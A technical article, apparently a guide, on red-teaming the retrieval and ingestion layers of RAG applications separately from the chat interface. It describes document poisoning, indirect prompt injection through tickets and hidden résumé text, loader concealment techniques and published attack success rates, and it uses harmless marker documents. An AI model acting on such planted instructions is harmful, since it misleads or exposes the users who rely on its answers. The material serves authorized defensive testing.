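# Red-Teaming the Retrieval Layer of an LLM Application Separately from Its Chat Interface

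## How an application looks up documents before it answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an application searches a document store and gives the results to a language model as context for its answer. A model on its own has only what it learned in training, so it lacks a company's private files and information about later events. RAG supplies both when a user asks a question, and the company can correct an answer by editing a document instead of retraining the model. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) calls the design the de facto industry standard for user-facing language applications.

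The retrieval layer is everything between the source documents and the model's prompt. Most people who use a RAG application see only the chat box. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find faults before someone hostile does. A red team can type awkward questions into the chat box, or it can plant a harmless document among the source documents and trace where it goes.

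### One document and one question

A hypothetical payroll software company runs a help desk with a chat assistant. A support engineer writes a wiki article called "Restoring two-factor login". Three weeks later, a customer types, "I got a new phone and now I can't sign in."

The article reaches the store through the ingestion pipeline, the software that collects documents, extracts their text, splits it, embeds it and writes it to the store. Every night, a connector copies whatever has changed on the wiki. An extractor then turns the page into plain text, dropping menus, fonts and layout. After that, the application works only with the extracted text, which can differ from what a person sees on the page.

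Next, the pipeline splits the text into chunks, which the application stores and retrieves as single units. The two-factor article might become four chunks of a few hundred words each. A passage on one subject is easier for the search to match than a manual that covers thirty, and it takes up less room in the prompt. But splitting the text can separate a passage from its context. If the first paragraph limits the article to administrators and the third chunk holds the steps, a search can return the steps without the limit.

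An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The pipeline saves each embedding, along with its text and metadata, in a vector store, a database that can find the embeddings nearest to a query. For the help desk, the metadata might include the article's source address, author and date, the groups allowed to read it, and its tenant, meaning the customer or group whose documents must stay separate from other tenants' documents in a shared store.

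Ingestion happens before a user asks a question. Ammann and colleagues describe it as asynchronous, offline work and note that the store may include a vector database but does not need one.

The customer's question takes a shorter route:

1. The application embeds the question.
2. It compares the result with the stored embeddings and fetches the closest chunks, say fifty of them.
3. A filter removes chunks that this customer has no right to read. Some systems apply the filter before the search instead.
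4. A reranker, a second model that rescores the chunks found by the first search, puts the remainder in a new order.
5. The application keeps the best few and pastes them into the prompt with its own instructions and the customer's question.
6. The model writes an answer from that prompt.

The top-k are the k highest-scoring chunks that a search returns. If k is five at the final cut, the sixth-ranked chunk has no influence on the answer. Searching by meaning is useful because it can match texts that use different words. The customer's question shares almost no words with "Restoring two-factor login", but the article can still rank first because the embedding model places the two texts near each other.

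In step 5, the company's instructions, the retrieved chunks and the customer's words all reach the model as one stretch of text. Databases solved a similar problem with parameterized queries, which keep a user's data separate from the command that handles it. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, so each countermeasure reduces the risk without eliminating it.

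### The similarity score

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the comparison in step 2 as a single formula:

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$$

Q is the question and T is one stored text, here a chunk. The encoder f_Q turns questions into embeddings, and the encoder f_T does the same for stored texts. They can be the same model or two different ones, perhaps trained together. Sim measures how alike two embeddings are, and S is the resulting score. The search computes S for the stored texts and returns the k texts with the highest scores.

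Two common choices for Sim are the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the results. Cosine similarity treats the lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It equals the dot product divided by the product of the arrows' lengths, so unlike the dot product, it does not depend on their lengths.

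The choice between dot product and cosine similarity can change which chunk ranks first. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands), and the question is (0.6, 0.8), chunk A is (0.8, 0.6) and chunk B is (2.4, 0.7). B ranks first by dot product (2.00 against 0.96 for A), but A ranks first by cosine similarity (0.96 against 0.80 for B). The two measures agree when every embedding has a length of one, as it does with many embedding models. A tester who wants to predict rankings still has to find out which measure the store uses.

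The formula has no term for who wrote T, when, whether T is true, or whether the person asking may read it, all of which matter more for security. An article by the company's own security team and a paragraph that a stranger typed into a web form get identical scores if their embeddings are identical. Only the metadata, the filters and the reranker can distinguish the two, and how well they do that depends on how people configured them.

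### Two inputs with different owners

A RAG application thus has two inputs. Questions arrive through the chat box. Documents arrive through write paths, a write path being any route by which text can enter the store. The person asking controls the question, and the company can inspect it on arrival, tie it to an account and refuse it. Control of the documents is scattered. For the help desk it might look like this:

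| Write path | Who can put text there | Who is likely to read it before the pipeline does |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki article | Employees with edit rights | A colleague, if the team reviews changes |
| Support ticket | Any customer | The agent who handles the ticket |
| Shared mailbox with an email connector | Anyone who has the address | Often nobody |
| Nightly crawl of a supplier's public manual | The supplier, and anyone who can edit the supplier's site | Nobody at the company |
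| File upload by an administrator | The administrator, and whoever wrote the file | The administrator, perhaps |

A customer using the chat box may not know that four of these five exist. The people who built it may not have a full list either, since each connector tends to belong to the team that asked for it.

Academic attacks use the same routes. Zou and colleagues list malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news posts, hostile websites and, for private company stores, insiders. They cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They assume the attacker cannot read the store or query the language model and, in the stricter of their two settings, cannot query or inspect the retriever either. He can only insert a few texts for each question he targets. An outsider who can email the help desk fits that description, even if he never opens its chat window.

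Most of what an attacker might try through the stored documents is poisoning, indirect prompt injection, or both. Poisoning means adding or altering stored documents so that the application gives answers the attacker wants. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content the model reads, rather than in the user's message. The two overlap but are worth distinguishing. A support ticket that gives a false telephone number for account recovery is poisoning without an instruction. The assistant repeats the number because it answers faithfully from its sources. A ticket that tells the model to do something the customer never asked for is indirect prompt injection. A filter that looks for instructions might catch the second ticket, but the first contains none and reads like ordinary support correspondence.

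How much harm an injected instruction can cause depends on what the model can do. Ammann and colleagues consider the risk particularly critical where the model can act, for example by calling other software. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026) quotes, in English, the current OWASP text on prompt injection. That text describes a case close to the help desk, in which someone plants text in a support ticket, feedback form or issue tracker, and another person's model then acts on it with access rights that the writer does not have.

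A hostile chunk also stays in the store until someone removes it, whereas a hostile question lasts only as long as its conversation. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an injection in a RAG store affects every later interaction that reads from it.

Research on attacks has focused mostly on the documents. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers whose main contribution is an attack, and in 42 of them the attack starts by placing malicious content where the application will later retrieve it. Only 4 of the survey's 56 defence papers work mainly at that point, by checking the integrity and origin of the stored knowledge. These counts cover academic papers and are weak evidence of how often criminals use such attacks, but they suggest that a company will find less tested protection for its write paths than it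 might expect.

### How OWASP came to list the risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation best known for ranked lists of software risks, which security teams use as checklists. It published its first Top 10 for LLM applications in 2023. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped model theft and added two entries, one of which, LLM08 "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", covers RAG pipelines and vector databases.

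OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* gives five examples of the risk: unauthorised access to sensitive data; leaks between users or tenants of a shared store, along with conflicts between sources; embedding inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs source text from its embedding; deliberate or accidental data poisoning; and behaviour alteration, in which retrieval changes the model's manner, for instance by making it less empathetic. These are different kinds of fault, so the entry is more useful to a red team as a list of places to look than as a definition. Inversion, for example, is an attack on confidentiality that needs no write access, while behaviour alteration can happen without an attacker.

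OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026, and the entry is now LLM09. SC Media says the entry covers the technology underneath RAG, AI memory and semantic search. It also highlights a warning that in shared systems, one customer may be able to infer things about another's documents even when authentication controls are in place.

The ranking method also changed. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database, and its classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort, according to ReversingLabs. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%. The project leads chose this split so that "one noisy year of data" would not overturn practitioners' judgment, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

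The entry's drop from eighth place to ninth means very little. Misinformation and unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources) moved above it and improper output handling moved below it, for a net drop of one place. Invicti lists the entry's scope as unchanged.

Incident counts may also be a poor measure of this kind of risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would have missed the 2026 list if incidents alone had decided the ranking, but the vote kept it first. OWASP argues that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if the risk were small. A poisoned article in a private help desk seems even less likely to leave a public record, because the company may never notice it and has little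 reason to announce it.

Ninth place is a poor guide to how much testing the retrieval layer deserves, because an attack through a document can involve several entries on the list. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) says that OWASP groups the entries into three rings. Prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning are entry points in the outer ring. Vector weaknesses are in the middle ring, with other faults that pass an attack along and amplify it. The inner ring contains the resulting damage, such as leaked data and misinformation. A planted support ticket could enter under LLM01 or LLM05, pass through LLM09 and cause harm under LLM02 or LLM07.

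## Why testing the chat box misses faults in retrieval

Suppose a tester files a support ticket with the hypothetical help desk. The ticket is a marker document, a harmless test document that carries a unique string. It also contains a payload, the part meant to change the model's answer in a visible, harmless way, such as by making it mention an invented product code. The next morning the tester asks about two-factor login in the chat window and gets an ordinary answer with no product code.

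That result is hard to interpret. The ticket connector may have failed overnight, so that the marker never reached the store. The marker may be in the store but rank ninth when the application keeps five chunks. Or it may have reached the prompt, where the model ignored it. For one marker document and one query, the stages combine like this:

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

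The vertical bar means "given that". The equation holds because a payload can change the answer only if the search has retrieved it, and the search can retrieve only what is in the store. A test through the chat box measures the product on the left and cannot show which factor on the right was small.

Over many attempts, a team can measure these probabilities as shares. Suppose that in 200 attempts, the marker reaches the store 180 times, appears in the top-k 90 times and changes the answer 9 times. The first factor is 180/200. The second, 90/180, is the retrieval hit rate, the share of test queries for which a stored marker document appears in the top-k. The third, 9/90, is the effect rate, the share of cases in which a retrieved payload changes the answer as intended. The product of all three is the attack success rate, the share of all attempts that succeed from end to end. Here it is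 9/200, or 4.5%.

Applications with the same attack success rate can need entirely different repairs, as these invented figures show:

| Application | Marker reaches the store | Search retrieves it | Answer changes | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.036 |

Application A stops most tickets at intake, B's search seldom ranks the marker high enough, and C's model usually ignores the payload. The three look identical from the chat box. Each has a 48% chance of showing no effect from the payload in twenty independent attempts, so a small test may find nothing. A fixed-context test would quickly distinguish B from C because it puts a chosen chunk straight into the prompt, bypassing the search. In twenty tries, the payload should change about sixteen of B's answers and one of C's.

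Each small factor can also grow on its own. A new connector could let tickets past A's intake check, a new embedding model could move the marker up B's ranking, and a new language model could follow the payload that C's current model ignores. If the small factor rises to 0.8, the product becomes 0.576 in each case, sixteen times what the chat test measured.

The formula assumes that only the marker could have caused the effect. That assumption can fail when the payload is an ordinary phrase. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) asked Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. With nothing planted, 17 answers already contained the attacker's target string. With one planted passage per question, 60 did, of which 46 were new. They then removed the planted passages from the prompt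 and ran the model again, and the target string disappeared from 45 of those 46 answers. A tester can't run that check from a chat window. Putting an invented string in the marker keeps accidental matches near zero, but a team still needs a run without the marker to confirm this.

### Opposite causes, same answer

Zou and colleagues published the clearest demonstration in 2024. The models they used are now outdated, but the logic of the experiment still holds. They took 100 target questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark with a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts, and chose a wrong answer for each. They then planted five texts per question in the store. The search returned the top five texts, and PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, wrote the answers. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained the chosen wrong answer.

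Their attack, PoisonedRAG, requires two conditions. The retrieval condition is that a planted text is among the top-k results for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when the planted text alone is its context. These correspond roughly to the second and third factors of the formula. The first factor is 1 by assumption, since the researchers put the texts into the store themselves. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 152 papers, still treats poisoning as requiring both conditions.

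Zou and colleagues compared their attack with others that meet only one of the conditions, or meet both by luck:

| Planted text | Attack success | Retrieval F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The question text alone | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| GCG suffix (a string optimised to force a given output from a model) | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| Prompt injection (an instruction to give the target answer) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Disinformation (a false passage) | 0.69 | 0.48 |
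| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.97 | 0.96 |

F1 combines precision, the share of retrieved texts that were planted, with recall, the share of planted texts that were retrieved. When five texts are planted and five are retrieved, precision, recall and F1 are equal, so an F1 of 0.48 means that planted texts filled an average of 2.4 of the five places. This differs from a retrieval hit rate for one marker, because an average of 2.4 could come from two or three planted texts on every question, or from five on about half the questions and none on the rest.

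The first two rows look alike from the chat box, with three wrong answers in 100 for one and two for the other. But the search returned the bare questions every time, and they failed because a question contains no false answer for the model to repeat. The search never returned the GCG strings, so they never reached the model. PoisonedRAG defeated the same application 97% of the time. A tester who had tried only the first two texts and looked only at the answers would have called the application safe.

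A tester who examined each stage separately could have predicted the stronger attack's success without building it. The first row shows that an outsider's text can fill every place in the prompt, and the disinformation row shows that the model will often repeat a false passage it receives. A text that both fills the prompt and makes a false claim should therefore succeed.

Failure to retrieve the GCG strings is enough to explain the result in that row, but the result does not show what PaLM 2 would have done with them. Zou and colleagues optimised the strings on Vicuna-7B, a much smaller model, so the strings might have failed in the prompt too. Only a fixed-context test could settle that. If the search really returned none of the strings, the two "successes" must be background of the kind that Dahal and Xiong counted.

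Disinformation text performed very differently on two benchmarks. On HotpotQA, its F1 was 0.99 and it succeeded every time. On MS-MARCO, which is built from web pages, its F1 was 0.36 and its success rate was 0.57. The model and search software were the same in both tests, but the questions and the store were different. A chat test on a demonstration store may therefore be a poor guide to the store that customers use.

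The 97% figure also comes from an attack that fills nearly the whole prompt with planted texts. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five texts in the context were planted, and success on Natural Questions was 48% with one, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Dahal and Xiong found a similar gap on HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B. With one planted passage per question, 60 answers in 100 contained the target, compared with 96 with five. A red team that plants a single marker will probably get results closer to the lower figures.

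More recent attacks need fewer documents, but their end-to-end figures have the same problem. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted one document per question and reports success rates between 0.61 and 0.91 across three benchmarks and four models. For Natural Questions, it indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half the store was hostile. For MS-MARCO, it indexed 9,139 clean passages and had its lowest success rates, 0.61 to 0.63. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so store size may not be the reason. The paper's retrieval measure doesn't settle this either, because it counts a hit on any planted document, even one written for a different question. A unique string in each marker avoids that ambiguity by identifying which planted document was retrieved.

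### An attack without a hostile user

Chat testing usually assumes that the attacker is the user, so the tester sends hostile messages and reads the replies. When the attack is in a planted document, the user is often the victim. The customer with the new phone types nothing suspicious, so a filter on user messages has nothing to block. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) notes that such filters cannot inspect retrieved documents. A red team can therefore test the filter with any number of hostile messages and still learn nothing about the ticket in the store.

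The risk extends beyond the laboratory. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao et al., 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability catalogued in 2025, in which a poisoned email could extract sensitive data without the attacker interacting directly with the user.

Chat attacks and planted texts also differ in timing. A chat attack happens while someone is typing, so a test can catch what an attacker could do that day. A planted text may have entered the store months earlier and have no effect until someone asks about its subject. A chat test that passed in March doesn't cover a ticket that arrived in April. If the tester plants a marker and asks about it five minutes later, the nightly ingestion job may not have run yet, in which case a clean answer doesn't show whether the system would handle the marker safely once it was in the store.

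A planted text reaches only the users whose questions retrieve it, and they may be few. Zou and colleagues tested a poisoned store with 1,000 questions that the attack did not target. In the black-box setting, planted texts were retrieved for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers. A tester who types general questions into the chat box will therefore see the poisoned application behave normally almost every time, and the few customers who ask the targeted question may be the first to see anything wrong.

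The company may also replace the model without touching the store. Dahal and Xiong repeated their HotpotQA test with Mistral-7B in place of Llama-3-8B, keeping the retriever, the store and the planted passages fixed. With one planted passage per question, the number of answers containing the target rose from 60 to 80 in 100. The background count rose only from 17 to 19, so the same passages did more damage with the new model.

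Some models can also be harder to fool. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that standard poisoning attacks on Natural Questions succeeded less than 31% of the time against two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ. When the attack also tampered with the retriever, so that it returned an instruction of the attacker's choice along with the false texts, success against those models rose to 94.75% and 93.00%. Tampering with the retriever requires much more access than filing a ticket. Still, a test through the chat window would have measured the combined resistance of the model and the original retriever, which largely disappeared when the retriever changed. A team that relied on that test might wrongly stop worrying about retrieval.

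Agents, meaning applications in which the model plans several steps and calls tools, complicate the one-query formula. *SoK* (2026), a review of agentic RAG, notes that every further search is another chance to retrieve planted text. If each of ten searches had an independent 3.6% chance of producing an effect, the chance of at least one effect would be 31%. Searches within a task are related, so that figure is only an illustration, and some of the limited evidence suggests a lower risk. Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time against an agent on three benchmarks, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% in the ordinary set-up. The agent wrote its own search queries, which may have matched the planted texts less well than the original questions did. A tester who sees only the agent's final answer cannot check that explanation, because the intermediate searches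 do not appear in the chat.

### Whether only end-to-end harm matters

Someone responsible for the help desk could reasonably object that customers are harmed only when every step of an attack works. If a marker reaches the top five results and the model ignores it, nobody gets a wrong answer, and engineers given a report full of such findings would spend their time fixing faults that no attacker could use.

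Good evidence supports the objection. The bare question text in the table above had a perfect retrieval score but succeeded only 3% of the time. *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) made a broader case against component scores by testing published attacks on complete RAG applications. Most of those attacks aimed to raise a document's rank, but a higher rank did not reliably produce the attacker's answer. Success rates mostly settled around 40%, or up to 60% when answers that gave both the right and the wrong version were counted. Two of the document types tested would have scored about the same on a retrieval count, because they gave the model an average of 1.90 and 1.92 planted chunks, yet one produced the attacker's answer for 10.9% of questions and the other for 19.3%.

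So a high retrieval hit rate alone should not be rated as severe as a demonstrated attack. A chat test is still not enough, because the end-to-end test that the objection calls for has to begin with a planted document. If the payload has no effect, the tester needs to know where it stopped, since either a working defence or a broken connector could explain the result.

Separate figures also let the team put an upper limit on attack success, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor. If documents from a certain write path reach the top-k for at most 1% of relevant queries, they can affect at most 1% of those answers, however easily the next model is misled. That limit holds as long as the team keeps the hit rate low. A low attack success rate alone offers no such assurance, because it may depend on something the company doesn't control, such as the behaviour of a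 model that its supplier can update at any time.

Some faults in the retrieval layer do harm without changing the model's behaviour, and the formula is unsuitable for these. Mu and colleagues write that a compromise at any single stage can bring down the security of the whole system. This is too strong for a planted payload, which has to get through every stage, but about right for confidentiality. If an outsider can read the vector store directly, confidentiality is lost even if nobody uses the chat interface.

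Researchers have often made the opposite mistake to chat testers by measuring only the last factor, the effect of hostile text once it is in the model's context. Chang and colleagues observe that most studies of indirect prompt injection assume the text is already there. In their own tests, unoptimised text was never retrieved under natural queries. An attack with a hit rate of zero is harmless however high its effect rate, and so is one that is always retrieved but has no effect. Some newer work measures both retrieval and effect. The benchmark in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) runs from ingestion to the answer and records changes in rank as well as attacks that show in the response.

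The most serious limit of separate tests is that multiplying rates measured with different documents may not give the success rate of any real attack. Suppose one marker has a hit rate of 90%, and a different chunk has an effect rate of 90% in a fixed-context test. There may still be no attack that succeeds 81% of the time, because there may be no single document that does both. Zou and colleagues note that their two conditions can conflict, and the bare question is an extreme case of this, satisfying one at the expense of the other. To estimate an attack's overall success rate, a team has to follow the same document through every stage and measure its effect on the queries that retrieve it.

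A fixed-context test with the payload as the only chunk may give a much higher effect rate than the real prompt, in which four genuine passages contradict it. It would also miss an attack that works only in combination with one of those passages. Dahal and Xiong tested for such attacks using 311 HotpotQA questions and planted passages designed to mislead only alongside a genuine one. With Llama-3-8B, the target string appeared in 27 answers, and only 7 of those required both passages. With Llama-3.1-70B, none did. Such attacks seem to be rare and unreliable so far.

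Finally, a determined attacker may achieve higher hit and effect rates than a harmless marker does, because nobody has tuned the marker to rank highly or to persuade. The measured rates describe that document and others like it. They don't measure how likely anyone is to attack, or how much a wrong answer about account recovery would harm a customer who believed it.

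## Testing the ingestion pipeline

The first factor in the formula, the chance that a planted text reaches the store, depends on the ingestion pipeline. A tester who can read the store can measure this chance without querying the model.

OWASP's 2025 entry on vector weaknesses describes an applicant who submits a résumé containing an instruction to recommend him, written in white text on a white background. The hiring system extracts everything in the file, and when a recruiter later asks about the candidate, the model follows the hidden instruction. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* puts the share of real résumés with hidden text at about 1% and reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025.

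Suppose the payroll company screens its own applicants this way. The red team can trace how far a résumé's text gets through the system by listing an invented certificate with a unique number, without including any instruction to the model.

### Listing the write paths

The team first needs a list of write paths that records who can write to each one, who reviews the text before ingestion, and which index (a searchable collection within the store) the path feeds. There may be no single team that knows every connector, so it also helps to work backwards from the store by listing every account and scheduled job that can write to it, then grouping the stored chunks by their source field. If a chunk's source doesn't match any listed write path, the list is missing a path.

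For the hiring system, the list might begin like this:

| Write path | Who can write | Who reviews it first | Index it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload form on the careers page | Anyone | Nobody | Candidates |
| Feed from a recruitment agency | Agency staff | The agency, supposedly | Candidates |
| Interview notes | Recruiters | Nobody | Candidates |
| Hiring-policy wiki | HR staff | An HR manager | Policies and Candidates |

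The last column can be harder to fill in than it looks. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts between police policies. A single pipeline writes to three stores: raw text with its headings, embeddings, and single-sentence requirements that a language model writes from each document during ingestion. In a hiring system built like that, a model would read the stranger's résumé before any recruiter asked a question. It might also drop the marker string when paraphrasing, so the tester would have to search the store of requirements for the invented certificate as well as its number.

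All four paths in the table end in the Candidates index, so the index is only as well protected as the weakest of them. The HR manager's review of the wiki doesn't stop someone who uses the upload form. Even if uploads make up only 2% of the chunks, one chunk that matches the recruiter's question may be enough for an attack. Text can also end up labeled with a more trusted source than the one it came from. If a recruiter pastes a paragraph from a résumé into her interview notes, the store will record a stranger's claim as a colleague's. The tester can check for this by searching for the marker under every source, not just the one through which it entered.

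OWASP advises companies to accept data only from trusted and verified sources. A hiring system can't do that because its applicants are strangers. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists even company wikis and shared documentation as sources a deployer may not fully control. A more realistic aim is to attach to every chunk a reliable record of how it entered the pipeline, so that later stages can treat it accordingly.

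### Acceptance

The team first sends a plain marker document, with nothing hidden in it, through each ingestion path from the least privileged account that can use it. The careers page requires no account, so the team submits the document there as a member of the public. To test a crawler that normally reads another organization's website, the team should point it at a page the company owns, because permission to test the company's systems does not extend to its suppliers.

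The tester then searches the store for the marker and records when it arrived, in which index, and whether anyone approved it. A document can acceptably enter without review, since nobody expects a recruiter to vet each résumé before the system reads it. The pipeline fails the probe if the list names a reviewer but nobody reviewed the document, or if the marker appears in an index that isn't on the list.

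Ingestion paths with a reviewer need a second test. The tester submits a harmless page, gets it approved, and then edits it. If the edited version reaches the store without another approval, the review covers only the first version.

A reviewer may also approve content that differs from what the pipeline stores, because the reviewer sees the page, not the extracted text. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, considers the risk greatest when one person inspects a file and another acts on the model's output.

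### Text that a reader cannot see

An extractor reads a file's internal structure, so it extracts white text as easily as black text. OWASP suggests using a tool that ignores formatting and detects hidden content, but these requirements conflict. A tool that ignores formatting lets white text through, because it can only detect that the text is white by examining the formatting.

The test résumé for this probe carries two unique strings, one in ordinary text and one in hidden text. A control copy leaves out the hidden string. (Guo and Wei pair each of the 6,200 web pages in their benchmark with a control.) After ingestion, the tester runs an exact text search for both strings in the stored text, because a similarity search returns only the nearest chunks and could miss them. The search should ignore extra spaces, which extractors often add.

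| Visible string in store | Hidden string in store | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Pass, for this file type and this kind of concealment |
| Yes | Yes | Failure: the store holds text that no reader saw |
| No | Yes | Failure twice over: visible text lost, hidden text kept |
| No | No | No result on hidden text: ingestion or extraction may have failed |

Without the visible string, a tester could easily mistake the last row for a pass.

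*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati et al., 2025) measures how often concealment works at this stage. It tests 19 techniques on five popular data loaders, the components that open files for a RAG pipeline, using Word, HTML and PDF files. The techniques fall into two groups. Content injection adds text that the reader can't see, as in OWASP's résumé. Content obfuscation disguises existing text, for instance with lookalike or invisible characters, so that the extracted version differs from the visible one. Across 357 scenarios, the attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time. The paper also reports high success rates against six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

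The 74.4% figure is good evidence that popular loaders do not reliably remove concealed text, but it is a poor forecast for any one company because it combines results from several loaders, formats and techniques. It may also be an average of other rates, since no whole number of successes out of 357 comes to 74.4%.

The study's code is public as Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*. Its documentation lists zero-size and transparent text as working classes of injection, but camouflage (which includes white-on-white text), text outside the page and text in metadata are still placeholders. The toolkit's file scanner covers only the obfuscation classes, so a clean scan would not rule out hidden white-on-white text like that in OWASP's résumé example.

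Later studies break the results down by tool. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, identified 25 mechanisms by which the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the page, and built a one-page test file for each. Six of the 16 processing stacks they tested turn PDFs into text for applications such as RAG:

| Text pipeline | Mechanisms that got through, of 25 |
|---|---|
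| PyPDF | 20 |
| Docling | 18 |
| PDFMiner | 17 |
| Unstructured | 17 |
| OpenDataLoader | 11 |
| LlamaParse | 10 |

PyPDF and PDFMiner included all 11 kinds of hidden text from the set in their output. OpenDataLoader's advertised hidden-text filters removed 3 of the 11 in the tested configuration. These figures count mechanisms, not attacks, so a score of 20 does not mean that 80% of hostile résumés would get through. An applicant needs only one working mechanism, and the best pipeline in the table left ten.

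Choosing a loader can take a single line of configuration. Liu and Ming compared seven PDF loaders for LangChain, a widely used framework for building LLM applications, and could tell them all apart by their output on two test files. A team should therefore repeat the probe whenever a developer changes the loader, even if nothing else in the application changes.

Li tested ten extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files by placing unique strings at many locations in them, much as a red team would. At 19 kinds of location, at least one extractor returned text that a reader would not see in the default view, such as speaker notes, hidden sheets and image descriptions. At 12 others, at least one dropped text that a reader would see. In Word files, Apache Tika dropped visible text at the fewest kinds of location (one) but returned hidden text at the most (three). The python-docx library returned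 hidden text at one kind of location and dropped visible text at six, including headers and text boxes. A pipeline that uses it could drop an honest applicant's name if she put it in the page header, so the test résumé should have visible strings in these places too.

Extracted text can also differ from what a reader sees. Li formatted a spreadsheet cell containing 1,000,000 to display as $1,000, and six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000.

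Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Beyond the Editing Canvas*, 2026) tested 13 Office extraction tools against 21 mechanisms for storing text that Office doesn't display, and every tool let through at least one. When they sent such files to four commercial LLM services, the services returned the planted fact in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the service. They excluded white-on-white text because Office does display it, so a team still has to test a Word version of OWASP's résumé itself.

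Too many ordinary files contain hidden content for the pipeline to reject them all. In Li's sample, drawn from government documents and open-data portals, 7% of Word files contained hidden text and 71% of presentations contained speaker notes. Hidden content is therefore a weak sign of an attack, and the tester should instead look for differences between the stored text and the page. One way is to turn each page into an image, run optical character recognition (OCR, software that reads text from images) and compare the result with the stored text. On academic papers, this took Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds per PDF. That may be too slow for every upload, but at that rate fifty test files would take less than twenty minutes.

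The test set should include at least one long file. Liu and Ming found that Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 mechanisms in documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, which suggests that it was reading images of the pages. At 120 pages, 21 of the 25 worked. The product had apparently switched to text extraction without telling the user. A company's pipeline could switch in the same way to save money.

### Scanned pages and images

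Some applications skip text extraction and index pictures of pages. *PIXELRAG* (2026) argues for this approach on the web, where some content appears only after a browser renders the page. White-on-white text would have no effect if it is also invisible in the picture, but the picture itself can still contain an attack.

*One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) planted a single altered image in stores of this kind. An attack targeting particular topics could spread false information with or without access to the models' internals. A general attack, meant to disrupt queries on any subject, worked only with that access. The embedding models ColPali and GME were notably resistant to the general attack but still vulnerable to the targeted one. Several common RAG defences did not help.

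*Vis-Poison* (2026) changed what a picture shows without planting text. In 180 cases where the search had already ranked the poisoned picture first, the attack succeeded 70.6% of the time on average, or 63.1% when the model received three pictures instead of one. These figures are closer to an effect rate than an attack success rate, because every case began with a successful retrieval. The pictures came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so results for scanned résumés could be quite different.

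For scans, the tester must find out which version of the page the pipeline stores. A scanned PDF often contains a picture of the page and a separate layer of text that the scanning software added. The tester puts one unique string in the picture and another in the text layer, then looks for both. If only the string from the text layer arrives, the pipeline has stored text that nobody reading the page would see. If the application indexes pictures directly, a text search cannot find the string in the picture, so the tester has to record the file's identifier before the upload and search for that instead. The probe fails if the picture cannot be traced to its source or is in an index that the inventory does not list.

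### Splitting

A payload that survives extraction may still end up in pieces. The simplest splitters cut the text at a fixed length, often with some overlap between neighbouring chunks. If chunks are C tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and overlap by O tokens, a payload of L tokens starting at a random position stays whole in at least one chunk with a probability of about

$$P(\text{whole}) \approx \min\left(1, \frac{C-L}{C-O}\right)$$

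as long as L is no greater than C. The formula ignores the ends of the document. A new chunk starts every C − O tokens, and the payload fits if it begins within the first C − L tokens after one of those starts. Any payload shorter than the overlap therefore always survives.

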